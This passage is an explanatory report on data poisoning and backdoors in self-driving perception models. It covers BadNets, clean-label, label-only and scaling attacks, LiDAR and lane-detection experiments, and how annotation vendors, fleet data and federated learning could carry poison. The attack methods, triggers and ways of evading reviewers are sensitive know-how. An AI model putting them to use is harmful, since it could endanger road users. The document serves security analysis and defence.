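# Channels for poisoning autonomous-driving training data: annotation vendors, fleet data, federated learning, public datasets and pretrained models

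## Driving data, training and backdoors: the basics

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves wrongly. For a self-driving car, the examples are camera images and LiDAR sweeps of roads, with labels that record what each one contains. LiDAR is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. A more worrying kind plants a backdoor, a learned fault that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. A car with a backdoor could stop at every stop sign its makers test but drive past one with a particular sticker.

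Many parties outside the developer's engineering team handle this material. Customers' cars record some of it, and contractors label some. Universities and other companies publish datasets and pretrained networks that developers build on. How much harm each party could do depends on its place in the process that turns recordings into a model.

### From the road to a released model

Engineers call this process a data closed loop or a data engine. In *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) surveyed industrial platforms and found seven common steps: acquisition, storage, selection, labelling, training, validation and deployment. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), the vehicle captures the data and does a first screening, and servers handle nearly everything else.

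Take a single frame, meaning one camera image. A car approaches a junction where a parked van half hides the stop sign, and the driver brakes hard. The cameras run all the time, and most of what they record is of no use for training, so software applies a capture rule, a test that selects which footage the car uploads. Emergency braking is a typical condition; *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists it beside sharp turns and close encounters. The rule has to run on the car's own computer during the drive, which favours simple conditions, as *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) points out. (Data engineers often call such a rule a "trigger", as that title does. It has nothing to do with the trigger of a backdoor.)

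The car uploads a scene, which is a continuous clip of many similar frames, and a second selection takes place on the server. Engineers want clips that show something rare or something the current model handles badly. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists automated selection with vision-language models, which process both images and text, as a normal stage of a current pipeline.

Next, a person or a program labels the frame by drawing a box around the stop sign and recording its class. Li and colleagues describe labelling as a cycle in which the developer writes requirements, people or algorithms produce a first set of labels, and a reviewer or a checking program compares them with the requirements. Labels that fail go back for another round. The people often work for an annotation vendor, an outside company that labels driving data. In offboard auto-labelling, software labels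 recorded drives on a server. Unlike software in the car, it can use later frames as well as earlier ones, including those from a second after our frame, when the van no longer hides the sign. A label that one model predicts and another model trains on is called a pseudo-label.

The labelled frame then joins a stored dataset. Developers train a model on that dataset, measure it on held-out images, test it in simulation and on roads, and send the new version to the cars. Failures start the loop again. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, verified failures determine which cases get new or corrected annotations, and the next round of training mixes those corrections with a sample of older data. An example added to the dataset once can therefore influence several later models.

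Some driving models don't need annotated bounding boxes. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) explains that in imitation learning, the training set pairs sensor recordings with what a human driver did at that moment, and the driver's action serves as the label. If the driver brakes hard at a junction, for example, the model is trained to reproduce that braking without anyone having to annotate it.

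### Why a model learns the mark

A sign classifier is a function F with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights θ. For an image x it returns a probability for each class of sign. Supervised training starts from images x₁ to x_N with recorded labels z₁ to z_N and searches for the weights that make the total loss small:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_{\theta}(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

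The loss L measures how far the prediction for one image is from its recorded label. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. The loss is zero when p is 100% and about 3 when p is 5%. The formula does not distinguish true labels from false ones, or relevant features of the image from irrelevant ones, so learning any pattern that helps predict the recorded label lowers the sum.

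Suppose a set of N = 10,000 images includes 2,000 that show stop signs. An attacker has put a small yellow square on k = 100 of those stop signs and labeled them as speed-limit signs. We can compare two models that are both perfect on the other 8,000 images.

The first model ignores the square, so it cannot distinguish the 100 relabelled stop signs from the other 1,900. Its loss is lowest when it gives every stop sign a 95% probability of "stop" and 5% of "speed limit". The total is then 1,900 × 0.051 plus 100 × 3.0, or about 397. The second model outputs "speed limit" when the square is present and "stop" when it is absent, and its loss is close to zero. Training moves the weights towards the second model.

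A large network could also reach a low loss by memorising the 100 images individually, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that a backdoor will form. But a small square shared by all 100 images is usually easier to learn. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the same explanation, that the content of these images contradicts their label and only the trigger predicts the label.

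A model can learn an accidental pattern in the same way as a planted one. If every snowplough in a training set appears in falling snow, the model may learn to recognise the snow instead of the snowplough. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without some assumption about the attack.

Researchers measure poisoning by count and by rate. In the example, the poison count is 100 and the poisoning rate, k/N, is 1% of frames. The rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it is a share of, since the same poison count is also 5% of stop signs. The share of scenes depends on how the poisoned frames are distributed. If the 10,000 frames come from 200 clips of 50 frames each, the attacker's 100 frames could fill two clips (1% of scenes) or be spread one per clip across 100 clips (50% of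 scenes).

Two more measures describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is the share of unmarked test images that it classifies correctly, so a model that gets 930 of 1,000 right has a clean accuracy of 93%. The attack success rate is the share of new stop signs marked with the yellow square that the model classifies as speed limits. If it does this for 180 of 200 signs, the rate is 90%.

Those two numbers come from different images, so the first does not reveal the backdoor. The second model above behaves exactly like an honest model on unmarked signs. Validating on images held back from the same tampered collection doesn't reveal the backdoor either, and could make the backdoored model look better than an honest one. A random 1,000 images from that collection would contain about ten marked stop signs labeled "speed limit". The backdoored model would be scored correct on all ten, while an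 honest model would lose one percentage point of accuracy for calling them stop signs.

### BadNets, the first case

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a road-sign detector. In their scenario, a customer sends a network design to an outside company for training and accepts the returned weights if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. They used a standard object detector of the time and 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a picture the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto signs in the training images and changed the labels of the marked stop signs to "speed limit".

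A network trained without a backdoor reached 90.0% accuracy on clean images. The three backdoored networks reached 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and they classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. But the backdoor triggered by the bomb picture lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a customer might have noticed by checking each class separately.

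In a second version of the attack, Gu and colleagues gave marked signs random wrong labels. When they tested the networks on signs with the yellow square, the honestly trained network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the backdoored network's fell to 1.3%. The sticker therefore causes some errors even without a backdoor, and a fair reading of an attack success rate allows for them. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used one photograph and no moving car.

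The backdoor also partly survived when the researchers took a backdoored network trained on US signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on marked ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from one without a backdoor.

BadNets does not show whether tampered data alone would be enough. Its attacker ran the whole training process, and in some tests on handwritten digits the researchers had to adjust training settings to make the attack work. (The paper's result that 10% backdoored images is enough also comes from the digits, not the signs.) A labelling contractor has no such control over training. But Goldblum and colleagues report that another team showed in the same year, on a simplified face-recognition system, that the method works without access to training and with significantly fewer poisoned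 examples. Later researchers, whose work NIST reviews, built triggers that change position from image to image, or that consist of natural reflections or ordinary objects such as sunglasses.

### Kinds of poisoning

BadNets uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. This makes the attack easy to notice, because anyone who opens one of the images sees a stop sign labeled "speed limit".

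In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, and the attacker manipulates only the image, point cloud or scene. The attacker now puts the yellow square on speed-limit signs, which annotators correctly label as speed limits, and hopes the model will associate the square with that class. This is difficult because the model can already predict the label from the sign itself, so learning the square reduces the loss very little. Goldblum and colleagues describe distorting the marked images slightly so that the sign is harder to learn and the model relies more on the trigger. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, since many attackers cannot change the labels.

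Label-only poisoning does the reverse, changing the labels but leaving the sensor data as the car recorded them. A backdoor planted this way needs a trigger that is already in the footage. For example, an attacker might relabel only the stop signs that have graffiti on them. Searching the images for altered pixels would not reveal the attack.

Any of these can also be used to degrade a model's overall performance, which NIST calls availability poisoning. NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose such attacks. Flipping labels arbitrarily may also require changing a large share of the training set before the model becomes unusable. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance and, unlike a backdoor, uses no trigger.

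Unlike these other attacks, a backdoor requires the same pattern to appear in the training data and later in front of the car. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. For a sign classifier, a sticker on a real sign can supply the pattern on the road. Stickers designed to exploit a model's existing weaknesses can also fool a model that has not been poisoned, but that is a separate problem, called evasion, and inspecting the training data would not solve it.

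### What each channel lets an attacker write

NIST classifies attackers partly by what they control, including the training data, the labels and the model's parameters. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) takes a similar approach to driving, with attack surfaces in the data, the model and the live input. The table applies this approach to six channels through which an attacker could reach a driving model. One is federated learning, in which vehicles send model updates instead of footage to a server that combines them. Another is a pretrained backbone, a network that someone trained earlier on other data and that a developer reuses as the base of a driving model.

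| Channel | Sensor data | Labels | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation vendor | Only if the developer trains on image files that the vendor sends back | Yes, for the batches it handles | No |
| Road scene | Yes, by changing what passing cars record | Not directly | No |
| Automatic labeller | No | Yes, for everything it labels | Its own weights, not those of the driving model |
| Federated vehicle | Yes, its own | Yes, its own | Yes, through the update it sends |
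| Public dataset | Yes, if the attacker can alter the copy that developers download | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Pretrained model | No | No | Yes, the starting weights, which later training changes |

Work by Goldblum and colleagues supports the federated and pretrained rows for machine learning in general. Goldblum and colleagues also note that a federated participant, despite its control, holds only a small slice of the training data. The vendor and road-scene entries are inferred from who handles what in the loop described above, and they could differ between developers. For example, if a company sends out low-resolution copies for labelling and matches the returned boxes to its own originals, the vendor cannot alter the training images, so the first cell in the vendor row no longer applies.

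The cells for labels are approximate, because an attacker with no access to labels can still cause wrong ones. If someone repaints a road sign and an automatic labeller misreads it, a wrong label enters the dataset. NIST cites related attacks on semi-supervised learning, where most training examples have no human label. In those attacks, poisoning a small fraction of the unlabelled data was enough to change predictions on chosen targets. Where a developer trains by imitation, whoever drives a fleet car also produces labels, because the driver's steering and pedal inputs are what the model learns to copy.

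## What developers disclose about their data pipelines

A dishonest annotator at an outside firm can poison a developer's data only if the developer sends footage out for labelling, and a dishonest car owner only if it collects footage from customers. Companies disclose these arrangements piecemeal, in privacy notices, job advertisements, talks and blog posts. Privacy notices are probably the most reliable, since regulators can hold companies to them. Speakers and recruiters can leave out details that don't serve their purposes. Tesla and Waymo have both published enough to compare. Tesla collects data from cars its customers own, while Waymo collects it from its own robotaxis.

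### Who labels the footage

Tesla first bought its labels from an outside company. Tesla said the supplier was slow and the quality disappointing, so in the years after 2017 it built its own labelling workforce, which had more than 1,000 people by 2021. Fortune (2022) reported that labellers in San Mateo, California, and Buffalo, New York, spent hours marking street signs and traffic lanes in images. At the time, Tesla was laying off about 200 Autopilot workers, most of them hourly, while its labelling teams in Buffalo kept growing.

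Tesla still hires labellers directly. In the summer of 2025, it was recruiting full-time staff in Draper, Utah, to label images and video from its vehicles with in-house tools (Tesla, 2025). Applicants needed no experience, and Tesla trained them on site. In April 2026, Tesla advertised a post in Buffalo, *Technical Project Manager, Data Labeling* (Tesla, 2026).

Tesla's labellers therefore seem to be mostly employees, though the advertisements don't rule out contractors for part of the work. An attacker would have to be one of those employees or recruit one. Managers do at least some of the checking. Another advertisement described managers who coach labellers and track their progress, and in 2021 Tesla was already keeping quality statistics on individual workers. Supervision like this finds careless labellers but is less likely to find a careful saboteur, because someone who labels 9,990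 of 10,000 signs correctly and falsifies the other ten is still 99.9% accurate. Having a second person label the same clip independently would be more likely to work, but outsiders cannot see how often Tesla does this, if at all.

Waymo has disclosed less. In a 2025 job advertisement, it described an internal Labeling Platform Team that supplies data for every stage of training. But contractors could still use a platform built in-house, so the advertisement does not show who labels the data.

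Outside firms also offer services beyond drawing boxes. In *On-Demand Travel + Transportation*, the outsourcing company TaskUs advertises annotating maps, sorting problems found in real driving logs, recruiting safety drivers and selecting critical scenarios for testing driving models. A firm that selects test scenarios could hide a backdoor by leaving out the ones that would expose it, without changing any training labels. This is an inference from the list of services, and the advertisement does not show which developers, if any, have bought them.

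Software now does much of the labelling, and many labellers check its output instead of drawing labels themselves. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Labelers Increasingly … On Autopilot* (2021) reported this change at Tesla, where networks had begun to label eight video feeds at once. Later that year Tesla said its automatic pipeline could label 10,000 clips within a week, a job that would have taken people several months. *Pseudo-labeling for Scalable 3D Object Detection* (Caine, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021), a study from Google Brain and Waymo, tested automatic labelling as a way to reduce costs, since each new city could otherwise need its own expensive set of 3D boxes. The researchers trained a "teacher" model on a tenth of the labelled drives in Waymo's public dataset and used it to label the remaining drives and others from a new city. They kept a label if the teacher's own confidence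 in it passed a threshold, usually 0.5. They then trained a "student" model on both the human labels and the teacher's labels. The student scored 58.9 out of 100 for average precision in detecting vehicles, compared with 49.1 for the same design trained on the human labels alone. This was research on public data and does not reveal Waymo's production settings. But wherever a developer labels this way, control over labels passes from a crowd of annotators to whoever can influence the teacher or its training examples.

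### Clips from Tesla customers' cars

According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, as it stood in July 2026, Tesla does not record continuously from customers' cars, and the cars can send only two kinds of camera recording to its servers. The car captures a "safety event" clip automatically after a serious event such as a collision or an airbag deployment. Tesla links this clip to the vehicle identification number, and it may include the time and location. A "fleet learning" clip comes from the external cameras and helps Tesla's models recognise things like lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. The car sends it only if the owner has agreed to data sharing on the touchscreen, and Tesla does not link it to the owner or the vehicle. Both kinds of clip last at most 30 seconds. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* lists the same two kinds for its driverless taxis.

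The owner therefore controls whether the car takes part, where it goes and what it passes. The notice describes no way for an owner to submit a chosen file as training data. Dashcam recordings stay on the owner's USB drive, and Tesla does not receive footage from Sentry Mode, which watches the surroundings of a parked car. So an attacker with an unmodified Tesla would have to place something in front of the cameras and hope the software selects that moment. An attacker who had broken into the car's computer might substitute other images, and outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's servers would detect the substitution.

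Tesla publishes very little about its capture rules. Its *Data Provision Disclosure* says the clips are several megabytes each and are collected "only in limited scenarios". Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, explained why in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. He said the fleet can produce roughly 500 years' worth of driving every day, nearly all of it dull. Collecting everything and filtering it later would waste resources, so his team first decides what counts as interesting, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road, and gathers only that. He gave no figure for how much the cars upload.

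This selectivity could help or hinder an attacker. Cars would never upload most staged scenes, but a scene that matched a capture rule would join a collection much smaller than the fleet's total driving. If a rule for one rare situation brings in 10,000 clips and an attacker staged ten of them, the poisoning rate is 0.1% of the clips for that situation, but only 0.001% of a training set of a million clips. Which rate matters depends on how the developer mixes the clips in training.

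Tesla's protection of owners' privacy also weakens provenance, the verifiable record of where a piece of data came from and who changed it. According to an early company statement quoted by Electrek, Tesla made it impossible to search its system for clips from a particular car. By that description, engineers who found a tampered clip could not search for others from the same car, though they could still look for similar scenes by content. Tesla may authenticate each car at upload and then discard its identity, or keep a temporary code that groups clips without naming the owner, but it has not disclosed whether it does either.

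Tesla also runs its own test cars. According to Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, these carry cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasound, and send their recordings to Tesla's servers for validation and to improve how its systems tell objects apart. Customers have no access to this data source, but a passer-by can change what the cars record.

### The driver as labeller

Annotators' labels matter less for part of what Tesla trains. Elluswamy described a single network that takes in roughly two billion units of input, consisting of video from eight cameras, audio, navigation instructions and the car's own motion, and outputs two numbers, for steering and acceleration. The network can be trained to choose the action that earns the highest reward or, in imitation learning, to copy what the human driver did. When Tesla uses the driver's action, whoever drives the customer's car supplies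 the label.

Elluswamy said that with so much input and so little output, a network of this design can learn spurious correlations. It might learn to brake because of something irrelevant in the picture instead of the turn signal of the car ahead. He was describing correlations that arise by accident, whereas a backdoor is a spurious correlation that someone plants on purpose. His remedies are more data from rare situations and extra training tasks, such as reconstructing the scene in 3D, which push the network towards the real cause. These might also make a planted pattern harder to learn, but his examples concern ordinary driving errors, so they don't show whether this is the case.

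Tesla tests new models partly in a simulator, a second network that generates what the cameras would show after each action. Engineers replay recorded failures with the new model in control, such as a drive in which the car went too close to a pedestrian and the human took over. Elluswamy argued that the two networks can check each other because Tesla trains them differently, but he also said that both learn from common data. A tampered clip could therefore reach both networks, though whether it would affect both is unknown. Replaying old failures is also limited because a backdoor that has never been activated on the road has left no failure to replay.

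### Waymo's fleet and footage for sale

No private owner controls the collection settings of a Waymo robotaxi. Fortune (2026) put the fleet at around 3,000 vehicles in at least ten cities in March. People on the street and the cars' human drivers can still change what the cars record. Claims Journal (2020) reported that humans had sat behind the wheel for almost all of Waymo's first 20 million test miles. In 2019 Waymo signed a multiyear contract concerning its test drivers with Transdev North America, which provides bus drivers and streetcar conductors to cities. Most of Waymo's rides now have no driver, but developers still have people drive robotaxis manually to gather data for a new city.

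Waymo relies heavily on software to sort the driving data its cars collect. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) described an AI critic that looks for undesirable driving in the millions of miles its cars travel each week. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" critics that analyse driving behaviour and produce training signals for smaller "student" critics, which pick out interesting or problematic scenes from the driving logs. The teachers also build evaluation datasets automatically. The critics therefore influence which footage receives attention and what counts as good driving.

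The Waymo Foundation Model underlies the critics, the simulator and the driving software. A fault in that shared model could in principle affect the driving software and the critics in the same way, and the critics would then fail to flag the resulting errors. This is an inference from the published design. Waymo may well train the parts on separate data or have people review samples of the critics' choices, but outsiders cannot see how much human review there is or who does it.

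Waymo's simulator relies partly on data from outside the company's fleet. In February Waymo (2026) presented a simulator built on Google's Genie 3, a model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos. Most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own road recordings. Genie 3's broader training lets Waymo simulate events its cars have never encountered, but it also means that people with no connection to Waymo made some of the videos. Their influence on the driving model would be indirect. In the August post Waymo linked this kind of interactive simulation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but did not disclose how much of its training takes place in simulation.

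Footage bought from another company would be a more direct route. Jalopnik's *Uber Wants To Turn Its Drivers' Cars Into AI-Training Data Gatherers* reports that Uber wants to put sensors on its drivers' cars and supply the recordings to self-driving developers. Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, gave the example of a developer that needs data from one school intersection in San Francisco at a certain time of day. Transport Topics reported that the chipmaker Nvidia has partnered with Uber to collect millions of hours of robotaxi driving data for training and validation.

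If the plan to record footage with drivers' cars goes ahead, both the driver and Uber will handle the footage before a developer receives it. The developer could inspect the files but would depend on Uber's records for where and how a car recorded them. Uber has only announced that it intends to do this, so its checks can't yet be judged in practice.

### How large the collections are

Companies publish miles driven much more readily than training set size. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), for example, gives Waymo's total as 200 million autonomous miles. The most specific account of a production training set comes from a 2021 Tesla talk, summarised in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The table compares these figures with the others and includes calculated conversions to hours.

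| Company and date | Published figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 | 1 million videos of 10 seconds (about 2,800 hours), with 6 billion labelled objects, in 1.5 petabytes | A training set | Dynamically Typed |
| Tesla, February 2026 | 500 years of driving a day (about 4.4 million hours) | What the fleet could record | Elluswamy |
| Waymo, January 2020 | 20 million miles | Testing on public roads | Claims Journal |
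| Waymo, August 2026 | 200 million miles | Autonomous driving | Axios |
| Nvidia and Uber, 2026 | Millions of hours | Data the partners intend to collect | Transport Topics |

Only the first row gives enough information to calculate a poisoning rate, and it is five years old. That entire training set equals about 0.06% of what Tesla's larger 2026 fleet could record in one day. It averages 6,000 labelled objects per ten-second video, so software must have produced most of the labels. Each video averages 1.5 gigabytes, hundreds of times the "several MBs" that Tesla now gives for a clip. Tesla may store the video in a less compressed form after receiving it, or it may have changed what it uploads.

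The 2021 talk also provides the best public evidence of how often footage enters a training set. Tesla took this dataset through seven rounds of "shadow mode" before the first release of that system. In each round, a new network ran in customers' cars without controlling them, and engineers used what they learned to collect more examples. An attacker who missed one round could have tried in the next, but the engineers also had seven chances to check the new clips for anything odd. Neither Tesla nor Waymo has published a schedule for retraining its current models or said how long old clips remain in use.

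### Federated learning

In all the arrangements above, footage goes to the developer. Federated learning would leave it in the car and send only model updates. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) lists lower storage costs, less data to transmit and fewer privacy problems as advantages. It names Toyota and Ford as companies exploring the method for uses such as object detection and turn-signal prediction.

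Garg and colleagues mention that Toyota and Ford are "exploring" federated learning, but only as background to their own simulation. The word could mean anything from a study on office computers to a trial on the road, so it does not establish that either company sells cars whose perception models were trained this way. In Tesla's notice, "fleet learning" means uploading camera recordings, which is different from federated learning. The notice also says that camera data is processed inside the car by default, but this refers to running a finished model and does not imply that the car is training one.

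In a federated system, every participating vehicle can change the model through the updates it sends. The server can compare updates with one another, limit the influence of outliers or test the resulting model on its own data, but it has no footage to inspect. Garg and colleagues point out that a car may have to delete old recordings to make room for new ones. The images behind an update could therefore be gone by the time engineers suspect it.

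The choice of task also affects how the data is labelled. For turn-signal prediction, the driver's use of the indicator could serve as the label. Object detection needs boxes around cars and pedestrians, and annotators cannot draw or check those boxes if the images never leave the vehicle. A carmaker would presumably need an automatic labeller on board, or would need to limit federated training to tasks where driving itself produces the labels. Buyers could not easily tell whether their car takes part in federated training, because a privacy notice that covers only camera recordings need not mention model updates.

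## Experiments with tampered files and labels from an annotation vendor

A developer that sends footage to an annotation vendor gets back labels and, in some arrangements, image files. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested what a dishonest vendor could do if it controlled both. They attacked lane detection, in which a model traces the lane boundaries in a camera image. Their trigger was two traffic cones close together beside the lane boundary, one upright and one fallen over. Cones look normal on a road, but they found no such pair in the common traffic datasets they inspected.

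### Wrong lane lines

Han and colleagues used TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 labelled training images. They pasted traffic cones into between 20 and 100 of these images (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew the lane boundary so that it led into the neighbouring lane. Then they trained four lane detectors of different designs on the altered dataset, each with its default settings. They measured the damage as the angle between the direction the car should travel and the direction implied by the predicted lanes.

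Without poisoning, the four models had average errors of 0.8° to 3.1° when the cones were present. With 20 poisoned images, the average error rose to between 15.8° and 24.6°. Poisoning 100 images raised it only slightly more, to between 20.8° and 25.4°. A car that followed a 20° error for 10 metres would end up about 3.6 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. On clean images, the backdoored models had an average error of at most 2.8°, about the same as the models trained without poisoning.

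Each of these averages comes from only 50 test images. Han and colleagues also claim a success rate of about 96% in the paper's introduction, but they report angles in the results tables because they consider a success rate misleading for lanes. Two attacks with the same rate can push a car off course by very different amounts. The researchers also placed real cones in front of two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small uncrewed vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. Real cones can therefore activate a backdoor trained on pasted ones, but the road tests were demonstrations, and the researchers give no success rate over repeated drives.

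This attack requires someone to paste the cones into the images as well as falsify the labels. A vendor that returns only label files would have to use an object already in the footage as the trigger.

### What a detection label contains

When a model classifies a cropped picture of a sign, the label is a single value, and an attacker can only swap it for another. A label for object detection is a list with one entry for each object in the image. In the notation of Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, an entry is

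$$o = [c,\ a_1,\ b_1,\ a_2,\ b_2]$$

where c is the class and the other four numbers are the coordinates of two opposite corners of the box. An attacker can change the class, move or resize the box, add an entry where there is no object, or delete an entry.

Deleting an entry works because detectors also learn from the parts of an image that have no box. During training, the software compares many candidate boxes with the labelled ones using intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In a typical detector, a candidate that scores above 0.5 against a labelled box counts as an example of that object, and other candidates count as background. If someone deletes the box around a pedestrian, the candidates that cover her become examples of background.

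Chan and colleagues tested four effects on the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the target class. Their images came from PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain general photographs rather than driving data. Each range in the table covers both detectors and both collections.

| Effect | Change to the labels | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
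|---|---|---|---|
| False object | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% |
| Local misclassification | Relabel each object that carries a trigger as "person" | 30% | 59–88% |
| Global misclassification | Relabel every object as "person" when one trigger is in the corner of the image | 30% | 47–76% |
| Disappearance | Delete the box of each person who carries a trigger | 20% | 55–80% |

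Creating a false object was easiest, since the model only has to recognise the pattern. Making a person disappear is harder because the model has to learn that the pattern overrides everything else that identifies a person. Detectors trained on untampered data missed fewer than 5% of people when the researchers added the same pattern, so the pattern was not simply covering them up. Chan and colleagues reported that performance on clean images fell by less than 10% in every case.

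At these high poisoning rates, a vendor would have to falsify between a tenth and a third of all the images, which might be more than its share of the work. The attack also depends on how common the target is. When the researchers tried to make sheep disappear instead of people, they could poison only 1% of the images, and the success rate was 37%.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that the usual success rate for local misclassification overstates the attack's effect. A detector can put two boxes on one object, and the measure counts the attack as successful if either box has the attacker's class. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on COCO with three detectors. All three assigned the attacker's class to more than 99% of the marked objects but also detected between 45% and 76% of them under their true class. A car whose detector reports both a pedestrian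 and a traffic cone at the same spot might well brake anyway, depending on how its software handles duplicates.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to put a backdoor in a detector, even at a much higher poisoning rate. Their own method cut detections of the true class to about 3% or less by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the model recognises a marked object correctly. This requires control of the training process, which an annotation vendor does not have.

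### Vehicles missing from LiDAR labels

In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used 3,187 LiDAR frames from KITTI, a public dataset of real driving data, and a detector called PIXOR. In each frame they poisoned, they picked two-thirds of the vehicles, added the points that a ball with a radius of 40 centimetres would produce on each roof, and deleted those vehicles' bounding-box labels.

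Zhang and colleagues trained a substitute detector and used it to find the spot on the roof where the ball most changed the detector's internal description of the vehicle. When 14% of the training frames were poisoned, the backdoored model missed 92% of vehicles with a ball at that spot, compared with 74% at a randomly chosen spot. Its detection rate in clean frames fell by 7 percentage points, which a developer could notice by comparing it with an earlier model. With 2% of frames poisoned, it still missed more than half of the marked vehicles. Two other detectors trained with 14% of frames poisoned missed 83% and 63% of marked vehicles.

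For a road test, the researchers strapped a cargo bag to the roof of a sedan and drove towards it in a car fitted with a LiDAR. A model trained with a trigger of that shape missed the sedan in 96% of 187 frames. All of these frames show the same sedan, so they are less varied than the number suggests. The success rate also includes any misses that an unpoisoned model would have made.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unlabelled car is easy to spot in a point cloud, so they designed a second version of the attack in which every real vehicle keeps its correct box. They generated clusters of points that don't look like a vehicle to a person but that a detector represents internally much as it does a vehicle. They put the ball on these fake vehicles, placed them in parts of the scene with a similar density of points, and left them without boxes. At the 14% rate, the model missed 75% of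 real vehicles that carried the ball.

The researchers tested whether people would notice the fake vehicles by asking 50 online participants to mark all the vehicles in a set of frames. Participants recognised the fake vehicles in only 13.5% of observations. This suggests a reviewer looking for missing boxes would pass most of these frames, but it does not show whether a trained LiDAR annotator would find the extra points strange.

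The attacker in this study contributes data, as a car owner might by uploading recordings with boxes already drawn, and knows the design of the developer's model. A vendor could carry out the same attack if it returned point clouds as well as boxes. If it returned only boxes, it could still delete the boxes of vehicles that already had something on the roof, but it could not add fake vehicles or choose the best position for the trigger.

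### Correct labels on altered images

Han and colleagues concede that their wrong lane lines work only if nobody at the developer inspects the images. Their second attack evades inspection by exploiting the step that shrinks each image to the size a model accepts. Some common scaling functions read only a few of the original pixels. For example, when simple bilinear scaling shrinks an image to a fifth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 25 original ones but is calculated from at most four of them. An attacker who changes only the pixels that are read can make the small image show something else while the large one looks almost the same.

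*TransCAB* (2022), whose attack first circulated under the name MACAB, states the attacker's problem as follows:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T \rVert_{\infty} \le \varepsilon$$

S is the large, benign image and T is the small image the attacker wants the model to receive. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to S that brings every pixel of the shrunken image within a tolerance ε of T. The greater the reduction in size, the easier it is to hide the change.

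In the lane experiment, Han and colleagues prepared files from 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images. A reviewer opening one of these files would see, for example, a right turn with correct lane lines and no cones. During training, the file shrank to an image of a left turn with the two cones in it, but the label still described a right turn. On test images with cones, the four models were off by 21° to 35° on average, while their errors on clean images barely changed. Two of the models had larger errors than with openly wrong labels, and the other two had slightly smaller ones. This is clean-label poisoning by the usual definition because the label matches the file that people see, even though it doesn't match the image that the model trains on.

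*TransCAB* applies the idea to object detectors, using a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it as the trigger. The attacker photographs someone wearing the shirt, erases the person from a large copy of the photograph, and correctly labels everything that remains. When the training software shrinks the file, the wearer reappears without a bounding box, and the model learns to treat people in that shirt as background.

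The experiments added such files to everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and tested the detectors on 16 videos. Poisoning 20 of 14,041 training images (0.14%) was enough to hide the wearer from a YOLOv4 detector in most frames, with almost no change in its performance on clean images. The success rate depended heavily on which 20 images the researchers used, with one random selection giving 59% and another 94%. The better selection had more front views of the bear, spread more evenly across scenes. Three selections made on those criteria gave between 90% and 94%.

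The attack's success also depended on the detector. Poisoned images prepared for YOLOv4 succeeded only 36% of the time on CenterNet, which has a different design, although poisoning 0.5% of the images raised the success rate to about 98% on both. Making the detectors mistake the wearer for a dining table generally took more poisoned images than making them miss the wearer. *TransCAB* attributes this to the large number of background candidates in training, many of which contain a person whose box is missing. A person with a wrong box appears only among the labelled examples, which are much fewer.

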